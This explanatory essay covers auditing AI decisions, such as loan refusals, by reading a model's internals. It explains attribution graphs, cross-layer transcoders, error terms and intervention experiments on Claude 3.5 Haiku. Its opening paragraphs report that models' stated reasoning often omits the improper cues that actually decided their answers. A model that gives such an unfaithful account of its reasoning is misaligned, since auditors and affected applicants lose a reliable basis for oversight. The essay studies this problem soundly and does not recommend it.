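The less often a model acknowledges the improper cues that influence its answers, the less an auditor can conclude when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Suppose an improper cue decided 100 out of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning never mentions the cue in the other 900. At Young's average rate of about 70%, the reasoning would mention the cue in 70 of the 100 cases. Of the 930 answers with no mention of the cue, 30 (about 3%) would still depend on it. At the 25% rate that Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure would be 75 out of 975, or nearly 8%, which is not much lower than the 10% of all answers that depend on the cue.

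The reply is therefore right about what an auditor can learn from reasoning that mentions a cue, but it gives little reason to clear a decision when the reasoning mentions none. An auditor can also follow up suspicious cases among thousands of answers, whereas a refused applicant has only one explanation and usually can't rerun the model with a different postcode.

### How an attribution graph is built

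Reading the model's internal calculation avoids relying on its own account. However, a single neuron, one of the units inside the network, usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons would be about as unreadable as a list of embedding coordinates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore explain the model in different variables, which they obtain by training a second network. Their method has five steps:

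1. Learn readable units. The second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons. It does this with units that are mostly inactive, so that each active one is more likely to represent a single concept. The researchers call these units features, but they are not the model's own variables, so "learned features" is a clearer name.
2. Build a replacement model. It is a copy of the original in which the learned features do the work of the neurons.
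3. Correct it for one prompt. The researchers fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at the values they had in the original model. They then add error terms that make up the difference between the two models at each layer and token.
4. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the active learned features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another.
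5. Simplify it. A program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output, and people group the remaining learned features by meaning.

In step 1, training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

where y is the output of one of the model's layers of neurons, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and the sum runs over all the layers. The sparsity penalty grows as more learned features become active. Like LIME's objective, this adds a measure of error to a measure of complexity. The penalty can't tell whether a person will understand a learned feature, so people have to look at texts that activate it and give it a name.

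Each arrow in step 4 represents the contribution of a node s to a node t. This contribution is aₛ · w, where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection. The contributions reaching a learned feature add up exactly to its total input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, learned features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

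### Why an exact match proves little

Without the error terms, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The researchers excluded prompts with very predictable endings, so the replacement may match the original more often on ordinary text. With the error terms and fixed attention, the replacement matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the error terms absorb everything the transcoder fails to capture.

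Suppose one layer of the original model outputs 5 on a prompt and the learned features produce only 3. An error term of 2 makes up the difference. On a slightly different prompt, the original layer might output 4 and the learned features 1. Adding the same error term then gives 3 instead of 4. A researcher can calculate a new error term for the new prompt and get another exact match, but this would work for any transcoder, however bad. Even if every learned feature were inactive, the match would be exact because the error terms would supply the whole output.

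Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, such as the tangent to a curve. The comparison slightly overstates what the error terms guarantee. They ensure that the replacement has the right value on one prompt, but not that it responds to changes in the same way as the original, whereas a tangent has the same slope as the curve by definition. The researchers test the replacement's response to changes by experiment.

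### Changing the model from the inside

If the graph is right about Dallas, suppressing the learned features for Texas should change the answer. This experiment has to be run on the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to an image generator, points out that an experiment on the replacement would agree with the graph by definition, because the graph describes the replacement.

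When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas group in Claude 3.5 Haiku, activity in the Texas group fell, the group for naming a capital was largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas group with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Tests of this kind can distinguish between models that produce the same outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs by a different mechanism. Similarly, the lender's two programs gave identical decisions, one using a yearly total and the other a monthly average. If an engineer overwrites the figure each program has calculated with €10,000, the first refuses the loan because its threshold is €24,000, and the second approves it because its threshold is €2,000.

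The graphs did reasonably well in broader tests. The influence of one learned feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made matching changes in the original model and the replacement model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

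The tests on individual examples were also quite easy to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of learned features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that some of the agreement inside the model follows automatically from how they make the change, so they consider changes in the model's answers the best evidence.

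Predictions made from the graph can be rough, as an addition problem shows. The model correctly answers 95 for 36 + 59, and the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the learned features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, as if adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed a separate path for the last digit, but it wasn't a reliable way to predict which digit the model would give.

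### Who can read the graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from these successes. Many failures occur because the method fixes the attention patterns, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a learned feature that responds to text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

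Even a simplified graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Removing more nodes and arrows makes the graph easier to read but leaves out more of the calculation. The table shows four versions of the graph for one prompt. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from learned features that are still in the graph.

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
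|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the two papers are simpler still, with a few labelled boxes that a layperson could follow. Nobody has measured how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

The labels are another source of error. For addition, the researchers could check what each learned feature responded to on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabeled several. For example, they had labeled a feature that detects "6 + 9" as representing any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many reasons for refusing a request, where no complete check is possible.

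Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs of other models, with an interactive viewer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group the learned features automatically, which would save much of the manual work. These tools help researchers, but a refused applicant would still need a specialist to explain the graph in a sentence. Someone would also have to check that sentence against the model.

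Counterfactual tests could show whether an attribution graph helps even a specialist predict what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test on three other tools that read a model's internal activity, and none improved a predictor's accuracy. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. Attribution graphs, which the experiment did not include, might do better because they show such links.
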